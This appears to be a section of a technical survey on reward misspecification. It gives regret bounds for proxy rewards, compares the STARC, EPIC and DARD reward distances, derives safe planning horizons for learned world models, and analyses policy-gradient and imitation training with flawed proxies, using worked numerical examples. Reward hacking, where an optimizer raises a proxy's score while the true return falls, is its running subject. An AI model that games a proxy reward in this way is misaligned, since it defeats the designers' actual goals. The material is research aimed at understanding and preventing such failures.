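The previous section's methods limit how far a policy can move toward a flawed proxy. If the flaws are small enough, these limits may be unnecessary. Theorem 1 shows that reversals are almost unavoidable, but they can be very small, as under the proxy (0, 1, 0.21). A designer who accepts small reversals can look for a guarantee that gets stronger as the proxy gets closer to the true reward. Such a guarantee requires a measure of closeness that tracks how much true return an optimizer could lose.

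### When every return is nearly right

Suppose that the true return J₁ and the proxy return J₂ differ by at most B on every policy. If an optimizer moves from π to π′ and the proxy return does not fall, then

J₁(π) ≤ J₂(π) + B ≤ J₂(π′) + B ≤ J₁(π′) + 2B.

The move lowers true return by at most 2B. Switching from the best policy under the true reward to the best one under the proxy is one such move, so maximizing the proxy has a regret of at most 2B.

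The same inequalities show that if the true and proxy returns of every policy differ by at most B, the true loss and the proxy gain add up to at most 2B, so they cannot both exceed B. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds a relaxed definition of hackability on this fact. Applied to rewards, the definition says that a true reward and its proxy are ε-hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return by more than ε and lowers the true return by more than ε. A pair whose returns agree to within B is therefore not B-hackable. The relaxed definition limits only the smaller of the two changes, so it does not by itself rule out a large true loss with a tiny proxy gain, but the 2B bound does limit that loss.

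An error of at most e in each reward changes any return by at most e/(1 − γ), because the occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ). The three-answer example has only one step, and the proxy's errors on A, B and C are 0, −0.1 and 0.8. The error in any return is therefore at most 0.8, and the regret bound is twice that, 1.6. This bound is useless because true returns lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1.

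Subtracting 0.35 from every proxy reward changes no ranking, but it reduces the largest error to 0.45 and the bound to 0.9. Multiplying the proxy by 0.2 before choosing the best shift lowers the bound to 0.82. No lower bound is possible, because a policy that answers C with probability 0.9 and A otherwise has the same proxy return as "always B" but a true return of only 0.18 instead of 1.

Comparing two reward functions by their raw values can be very misleading. A reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but rank all policies identically. A very small multiple of a reward is close to its own negative, though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

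### STARC distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid both problems. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". Computing one takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function R by a canonical version c(R). The map c must be linear, and it must give two reward functions the same canonical version exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
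2. Divide c(R) by its length, unless it is zero. Any norm can serve as the measure of length.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, using a norm or any distance that stays within constant factors of one.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under that policy. The canonical reward is then

c(R)(s, a) = R(s, a) − V(s) + γ · (expected V of the next state).

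This is the advantage of action a, the amount gained by taking a once and then following the fixed policy, rather than following it from the start. Another way is the projection that Karwowski and colleagues use to define the angle between two rewards.

This example uses the two-state environment, proxy and true reward from the section on finite policy sets, with a fixed policy that chooses each action by a coin toss. Under the proxy, V is 3 in both states. Staying in state 0 earns 0, so its canonical reward is 0 − 3 + 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The full list of canonical rewards is below, with the trivial reward from the first section for comparison.

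| | Stay in 0 | Leave 0 | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, canonical | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True reward, canonical | −1.525 | 1.525 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| Trivial reward, canonical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have Euclidean lengths 2.236 and 2.221. If we divide each row by its length, the Euclidean distance between the results is 0.081. With this normalization and distance, opposite rewards are 2 apart. Every STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

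### Upper and lower bounds on regret

The main theorems of *STARC* hold for finite environments and compare the true loss with the range of J₁, the gap between the highest and lowest true returns. For a given environment and a given STARC distance d, there is a constant U such that every move from π to π′ that does not lower the proxy return satisfies

J₁(π) − J₁(π′) ≤ U · (range of J₁) · d.

There is also a positive constant L such that, for every true reward and proxy, some change of policy that does not lower the proxy return lowers the true return by at least L · (range of J₁) · d. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

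The upper bound follows from the elementary one. If the standardized rewards are close, their returns are close on every policy. A change of policy that doesn't lower the learned return can therefore lower the true return by at most twice the largest difference between the two. Multiplying this bound by the length removed in the second step bounds the loss under the original true reward, and that length is at most a constant times the range of J₁.

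For the lower bound, Skalse, Motwani and their coauthors show that two nontrivial standardized rewards at distance d are separated by an angle of at least a constant times d. As in the proof of Theorem 1, one can start from a policy that allows a small step in any direction and take a step that is perpendicular to the projected proxy and points partly against the true reward. This step leaves the proxy return unchanged and lowers the true return in proportion to the sine of the angle. If the angle exceeds 90°, a step directly against the true reward raises the proxy return.

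For the examples so far, the distances and the exact worst losses are as follows.

| True reward and proxy | Distance | Worst loss as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state environment | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Three-answer example | 0.913 | 0.82 |
| Any nontrivial reward and its negative | 2 | 1 |

In the two-state environment, the worst move starts from "always go to state 1", which returns 3 under the proxy and 3.3 under the true reward. It ends at a policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.4, which returns 3 under both. The true return falls by 0.3, out of a range of 4.

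The constants depend on the environment and the chosen norms, and can be large. If the second step divides by the range of returns and the third takes the largest single difference between the rewards, the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this guarantees a loss of at most 10% of the range only if the distance is at most 0.0005. That requirement is less extreme than it looks because the standardized returns have a range of only 1, and an advantage of 0.01 at every step adds up to that whole range.

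Any distance that bounds worst-case regret both above and below must agree with the STARC distances up to constant factors, and the projected angle must too. Researchers can still improve the constants or use a weaker notion of regret. The current notion covers the worst possible pair of policies rather than those a real optimizer is likely to visit.

### Why earlier distances lack these bounds

EPIC, which Gleave and others introduced in 2020, also removes potential shaping and ignores scale. It draws states, actions and next states independently at random and computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation on these draws between the two rewards after shaping is removed. The result lies between 0 and 1. Since the draws don't depend on how the environment works, they include transitions that can never happen.

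In the same two-state environment, suppose the true reward and the proxy both give 100 for impossible transitions, those where the agent takes one action and lands in the other action's state. On the possible transitions, the true reward gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, and the proxy does the reverse. The two rank all policies in opposite orders, yet with uniform draws their EPIC distance is only 0.007. Their STARC distance is 2, the maximum.

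EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but that bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward function, not by the range of its returns. In this example, the unattainable rewards of 100 inflate the size, so the bound holds but is uninformative. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, EPIC has no upper bound on regret relative to the range of returns. It has no lower bound either, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, changing the 100s to 0 in the true reward leaves every policy's return the same, but the EPIC distance between the original and changed rewards is positive.

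A later distance, DARD, uses the environment's transitions, but impossible transitions can still affect it, and it was introduced without a regret bound. EPIC does not depend on the environment, which is useful when it is unknown where a learned reward will be optimized. Computing a STARC distance requires at least samples of the environment's transitions.

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse, Motwani and their coauthors generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and scored 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured regret only between optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on advantages and Euclidean lengths. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm affected EPIC much more, and one combination of norms reduced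 its correlation to 0.052.

Estimates of a STARC distance, made by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, correctly ordered four alternative rewards by their distance from the true one. But the estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping, where the actual distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, where the actual distance is 2. Errors like these make the regret bounds unusable with such estimates, even if the ordering is right. Measuring the distance also requires the true reward, so it is suited to testing reward-learning methods on tasks where that reward is known and to proving theorems about those methods.

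### A safe horizon for wrong transitions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon for agents that plan with a learned world model. Within this horizon, no reversal exceeds a tolerance ε under both the real and the predicted transitions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and predicted next-state distributions. This is the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability of any set of next states.

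The elementary argument applies once we know how much the two returns of a policy can differ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced an older bound that becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in practice. Their version gives

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

In the worst case, the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, worth h in total, but in reality each step carries a probability δ of ending up somewhere that never pays again. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

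H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Planning with the model instead of the real transitions reduces the agent's return by at most 2 units, by the same 2B bound.

The formula for H cannot be improved, because the earlier example of the agent on a ledge attains it. At γ = 0.9, confusing the safe action with the risky one lowers the return by about 0.83, which is within the tolerance. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100 for an action that returns about 50.

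A simpler sufficient condition is h < √(ε/δ), so doubling the horizon requires a model about four times as accurate. Errors in rewards do less harm than errors in transitions, because a wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs, while a wrong transition can lose all the reward that would have followed. The table gives the largest errors that keep B at or below a tolerance of 1.

| Effective horizon | Error in every reward | Error in every transition |
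|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as returns grow. If the designer instead tolerates a tenth of the highest possible return, rewards can be off by up to 0.1 at any horizon, and the permitted transition error at a horizon of 1,000 rises to about 0.0001.

### Small average error, large loss

The elementary bound and the safe horizon both require a limit on the learned reward's largest error anywhere. A designer who learns a reward from data usually measures the average error on held-out data instead. Skalse, Motwani and their coauthors point out that a test set can show the reward is accurate only on the distribution that produced the data, and that optimization changes this distribution.

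All of a learned reward's error can fall on one rarely sampled answer. Suppose the true rewards are those of the three-answer example, and the data contain A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.499 and C with probability 0.001. The learned reward is exactly right about A and B but gives C 1.1 instead of 0.2. Its mean absolute error is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and a test set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no C and so showing zero error. Yet a system that maximizes the learned reward always answers C and loses 0.8 of true return.

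A low enough average error rules this out. To make C the top answer, the learned reward must overrate it by at least 0.8 relative to B, which requires an average error of at least 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. Any learned reward with an average error below 0.0008 therefore ranks B first. In general, if every answer has a probability of at least p in the data and the average error is ε, the answer that maximizes the learned reward has a true reward at most ε/p below that of the best answer, because the errors on those two answers add up to at most ε/p.

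The guarantee holds, but it requires a very small average error. With a million equally likely answers, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires an average error of one ten-millionth. The requirement is stricter in tasks with many steps, because a policy may be able to return repeatedly to one rarely sampled state and action, collecting the same error each time.

A KL penalty toward the data distribution helps if the learned reward has a limited range. With the learned reward above and β = 10, the penalized policy gives C a probability of only about 0.5% and has a true return of 0.996. But if learned rewards can be arbitrarily high, the penalty offers little protection against rare errors. For example, if the learned reward for C is 1.84, the average error is 0.0016, but the penalized policy gives C a probability of 90% and has a true return of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for a policy that copies the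 data.

If C were a thousand times rarer in the data, its learned reward would have to rise from 1.84 to 2.53 to produce the same policy, and the average error would fall to about 0.0000023. The required overestimate grows with the logarithm of C's rarity, while C's weight in the average shrinks in proportion to its probability. So for any fixed β, no positive average error is small enough to guarantee safety in all cases unless there is also a lower limit on how rare an answer can be or an upper limit on the learned rewards.

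### What finite samples can miss

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that with large task spaces and finite samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The paper models alignment as a conversation in which humans and AI systems, who may have different prior beliefs, exchange messages until their expectations about a list of objectives nearly agree.

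The claim rests mainly on a lower bound for agents that estimate each other's beliefs by random sampling. Nayebi states that for any protocol of this type, there is a task and a pair of agents whose priors differ by ν and who must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before sending their first message. This is expected, since an event of probability ν takes about 1/ν random draws to appear. In the extreme construction, ν shrinks as e^(−D), where D is the number of possible states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D and reaches about ten trillion with 30 states.

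The number of samples needed is exponential because the rare state is so improbable, not because there are many states. Agents in the model can also evaluate an objective at any state they choose, so 30 evaluations would be enough to find a disastrous one. They need the ten trillion samples to learn how likely another agent considers that state.

Nayebi extends the claim to agents with unlimited computing power, using another lower bound. For one class of protocols, the number of bits the agents must exchange grows at least in proportion to D. But the same paper proves that such agents do reach agreement after a finite number of messages, so the bound sets a minimum amount of communication for agreement and does not make failure inevitable.

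Neither result involves an optimizer or a proxy return that rises while the true return falls, and the main text doesn't formally define reward hacking. The sampling bound supports only the claim that random sampling within a realistic budget will miss some rare states. Reward hacking also requires a proxy that overrates one of those states and an optimizer that can reach it.

Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety, for example by searching for failures instead of sampling evenly. In the three-answer example, the learned reward's ranking shows where to search. It wrongly ranks C first, and a single expert rating of C would expose the error. Skalse, Motwani and their coauthors consider this kind of check, which optimizes the learned reward and then scores the resulting policy with the true one. They object that it takes a lot of resources and that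 a bad result may come from the optimizer rather than the reward.

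## Guarantees that depend on the training algorithm

A learned reward that fails under one training algorithm may do no harm under another. Unhackability is deliberately defined without reference to the training algorithm, so a proxy can count as hackable because of two policies that no training run would compare. Other results concern whether a particular algorithm's steps raise the true return.

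### A single policy-gradient step

Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards, change a model's parameters in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the parameters. A step of size η adds ηg₁ to the parameters and changes the true return by

η · (g₁ · g₂) + terms of order η².

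If the gradient of the proxy return, g₁, and the gradient of the true return, g₂, form an acute angle (g₁ · g₂ > 0), a small enough step along g₁ raises the true return. If g₂ changes by at most L per unit of distance, any step size η below 2(g₁ · g₂)/(L‖g₁‖²) is small enough.

In the three-answer example, suppose the model uses a softmax policy, which has one adjustable score, called a logit, for each answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The gradient of the proxy return with respect to the logit of answer a is π(a) · (r(a) − J₁), where r(a) is the answer's proxy reward and r(a) − J₁ is its advantage over the current average. At the uniform policy, the gradients are as follows.

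| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy return | −0.211 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| True return | −0.133 | 0.200 | −0.067 |

The dot product is 0.028 + 0.018 − 0.008 = 0.038, so a small step raises the true return. The angle between the gradients is 54.3°, the same as the projected angle between the two rewards, because at the uniform policy each gradient is one third of its projected reward. A step with η = 1 raises the true return from 0.400 to 0.435, slightly less than the first-order estimate of 0.438.

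The guarantee covers only that step. If training continues in very small steps, the angle widens to 90° when B's probability is about 38% and C's is about 49%. The true return peaks there at about 0.48, below the 0.526 that the KL-penalized policy reached, and then falls toward 0.2. Policy gradient does worse because it moves each logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so A's remaining probability shrinks slowly while C's small lead over B is self-reinforcing.

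The angle also depends on how the parameters control the policy. Suppose the rewards and starting policy are the same as before, but the model can't distinguish A from B and its only parameter is the logit of C. The proxy gradient is then 0.122 and the true gradient is −0.067, so even the first step lowers the true return.

*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) proves a version of the condition with some slack, g₁ · g₂ ≥ c‖g₁‖² − ε, where c and ε are positive constants. The proof mostly uses the chain rule to extend an assumption to the policy's parameters. The bound guarantees an acute angle between g₁ and g₂ only while ‖g₁‖² is greater than ε/c. Gradients normally shrink as training converges, so the guarantee tends to lapse late in training.

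### Why ranking accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that an accurate reward model can still train a language model very slowly. Training speed also depends on the reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the current language model's outputs. If all the likely outputs get nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

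The first theorem of Razin and colleagues covers any model that writes one token at a time through a softmax, trained with exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least a constant times v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. They prove this by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

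Their second theorem concerns policies with a separate logit for each output. From any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true return arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly.

Adding a fourth answer to the running example gives a milder case. D is gibberish with a true reward of −1, and the model almost never produces it. Compare two proxies:

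| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | |
| Accurate proxy | 0.99 | 1 | 0.992 | −1 | 6 of 6 |
| Inaccurate proxy | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 5 of 6 |

If A, B and C start out equally likely, the inaccurate proxy at first raises the true return about 60 times as fast as the accurate one. The accurate proxy uses nearly its whole range to separate D from the other answers, so its reward varies little for a model that never answers D, and training is slow. In the long run, though, the accurate proxy leads to "always B" and the inaccurate one to "always C", so high variance doesn't ensure a good outcome.

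A model that often produced gibberish would learn a lot from the accurate proxy. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model it is used to train, which Razin and colleagues also prove. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward.

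### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which errors in a proxy hurt policy gradient. They analyze a single prompt with finitely many outputs, exact gradients and very small steps. Each output has a feature vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's parameters. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the logit of output y changes at the rate

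π(y) · (r(y) − J₁).

An output therefore gains quickly only if it is both likely and better than average under the proxy. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Error in the proxy | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | harmful | training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output, likelier than the best one, gets a middling score | harmful | training stalls at the bad output |
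| An output gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | benign | the output usually loses probability anyway |
| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | benign | the output hardly affects the gradient |
| A mediocre output, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | beneficial | training no longer stalls at the mediocre output |

The first benign class is based on the formula for the logits, not on a theorem about the final result. It has exceptions because an output that scores below average still affects the average. In the three-answer example, raising A's proxy reward from 0 to 0.87 raises the average to 0.923, so A still loses probability. But B, at 0.9, is now below average too, and the first step lowers the true return.

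For the second benign class, Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy up to a time T. More precisely, the total variation distance between the two policies is at most ε if the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B the length of the longest feature vector. The proof uses the fact that no logit can change faster than 2B² per unit of time, so a rare output's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(4B²T). With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the permitted probability is about one in a million for T = 1 but only 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for T = 5. The theorem says little about long runs. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer, training on the original proxy eventually leads to "always C", however rare C is at the start.

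### How a wrong proxy can train faster than the true reward

The beneficial class is the most surprising. For example, three outputs could have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 (the values Shang and colleagues use in their simulations) and starting probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. The average reward is then −0.08. Under the true reward, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, while the second output's rises at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about 40 times as fast.

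Probability moves to the mediocre output, and the average reward soon approaches 0.8. The best output's advantage is then only about 0.2, and its probability has dropped to about 0.03%, so its logit hardly moves. The best output takes about 17,000 units of time to reach a probability of 90%, where time is the number of steps multiplied by their size.

If the proxy instead gives the mediocre output −1, the same as the bad one, then only the best output has an above-average reward. Its probability therefore rises from the start and reaches 90% after about 40 units of time. This proxy is hackable by Theorem 1, yet it leads to the best policy hundreds of times sooner than the true reward does. For roughly the first 38 units of time, however, training on the true reward gives a higher true return, because it puts most of the probability on an output worth 0.8.

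Shang and colleagues point out that the delay under the true reward comes from a later collapse in reward variance, when nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output. Initial variance can't explain the speed-up under the proxy, because it is higher under the true reward (0.81) than under the proxy (0.04).

Their theorem shows that as the best output's starting probability p shrinks, training time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most as fast as p^(−1) under the proxy. The guaranteed ratio between the two times therefore becomes arbitrarily large, but it grows very slowly, increasing tenfold only when p becomes ten trillion times smaller. In the example above, the time under the true reward grows roughly as p^(−2), so the actual gap can be much larger than the theorem guarantees.

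The theorem's conditions are narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, they require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs to start with a total probability between 4% and 8%. Stalling also occurs outside these conditions, as in one of the simulations where the best output starts at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%.

The second harmful class comes from swapping the proxy and the true reward in the theorem. If an output has a low true reward but a middling proxy score, training can stall at that output for a long time, even though the proxy ranks the best output first.

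Whether an error helps also depends on the outputs' features. If the feature vectors of the mediocre and best outputs have a negative dot product, making one output more likely makes the other less likely. This lengthens the delay under the true reward, and from some starting points the true return never reaches the mediocre output's reward. If the features are very similar, learning the mediocre output helps the model learn the best one, so scoring the mediocre output low is harmful. For instance, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a mediocre output that starts with 95% probability, Shang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the true return can never exceed 0.81.

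The benefit of a proxy error can also disappear under a different optimizer. In the example with 1%, 50% and 49%, best-of-4 sampling with the true reward has a true return of 0.70, because four draws nearly always include an output that is at least mediocre. The proxy that scores the mediocre output −1 helped policy gradient, but it removes almost all the benefit of sampling. The true return falls to −0.05, because best-of-4 usually chooses at random between mediocre and bad outputs.

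### Two tests on language models

Shang and colleagues used their benign classes to modify ranking accuracy. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse outputs score below the language model's average, since such outputs should not gain probability. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to rare outputs, a change based on the second benign class, did not consistently help.

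In the other test, Qwen3-1.7B had to write responses that satisfied two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

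This is evidence for the stalling mechanism, but not for a general rule against partial credit. In some runs with unequal constraints, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The all-or-nothing reward is almost always 0 for a model that almost never satisfies both constraints, so the model can learn nothing from it.

### Imitating successful attempts

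Another common method is to collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives how this affects the true return when a proxy determines which attempts count as successful.

For a single choice, let Q(a) be the probability that answer a succeeds and V the average success rate of the base policy π₀. By Bayes' rule, the successful attempts contain answer a with probability

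π₊(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a)/V.

Russo proves that this policy maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The data determine the limit through the action influence, which is the variance of Q under the base policy divided by V². At every state, the action influence equals both the relative gain from switching to π₊ for one step and the chi-squared divergence. If two equally likely actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the action influence is 0.0001, and imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005.

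A criterion is faithful if it accepts each attempt with a probability equal to its true reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Imitation under a faithful criterion never lowers the true return. For a proxy criterion, Proposition 7.1 of the paper gives

(true gain under the proxy) / (true gain under the faithful criterion) = alignment × √(proxy influence / faithful influence).

The alignment is the correlation between the true and proxy advantages over the base policy's actions. In the proof, the gain under the proxy equals the covariance of the two advantages divided by the proxy's success rate. The gain under the faithful criterion equals the variance of the true advantage divided by the true success rate. The formula is the ratio of these two gains.

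The three-answer example starts from the uniform policy and includes both good and bad proxies. The first column lists how often A, B and C count as successes.

| Success rates | Alignment | Root of influence ratio | Relative gain | True return after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.2 (faithful) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.867 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 (original proxy) | 0.583 | 0.657 | 0.383 | 0.579 |
| 0, 1, 0 (only B) | 0.982 | 1.309 | 1.286 | 1.000 |
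| 0, 0, 1 (only C) | −0.327 | 1.309 | −0.429 | 0.200 |

Accepting only B does better than the faithful criterion. It loses a little alignment because it treats C as no better than A, but it separates B from the rest more sharply. Accepting only C separates the answers just as sharply but halves the true return. A designer can measure the proxy's influence by how far the policy moves, and accepting only B moves it as far as accepting only C. The two criteria differ in alignment, which depends on the true reward.

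The original proxy still improves on the base policy. One round of imitation produces the same mixture of B and C at which Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule halted.

Russo uses the formula to explain the common practice of counting an attempt as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. His example has 100 actions with random rewards. One action's reward averages 0.9 and is usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often near 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds 92% of the time and the others between about 25% and 35%, so a round of imitation gains about two and a half times as much as with the faithful criterion. With a threshold of 0.99, the good action succeeds only 1.5% of the time, while the others succeed between 3% and 14% of the time. Imitation then favors the volatile actions, and the true return falls.

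In a task with several steps, the formula applies to one state at a time and assumes that the agent follows the base policy afterwards. If the alignment is positive at every state, Russo's argument for the faithful criterion also works for the proxy, and the true return of the whole new policy can't be lower than the base policy's. A single state with negative alignment voids this guarantee. The result also assumes perfect imitation with unlimited data. For language models, an excess imitation loss of δ can change the success rate by up to √(δ/2), which is 0.1 when δ is 0.02.

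The guarantee also covers only one round, because alignment changes with the policy. After one round on the original proxy, the model answers only B or C, the pair that the proxy misranks. The second round lowers the true return from 0.579 to 0.558, and by the eleventh round the true return is below the base policy's 0.4. With the faithful criterion, every further round raises the true return toward that of "always B".
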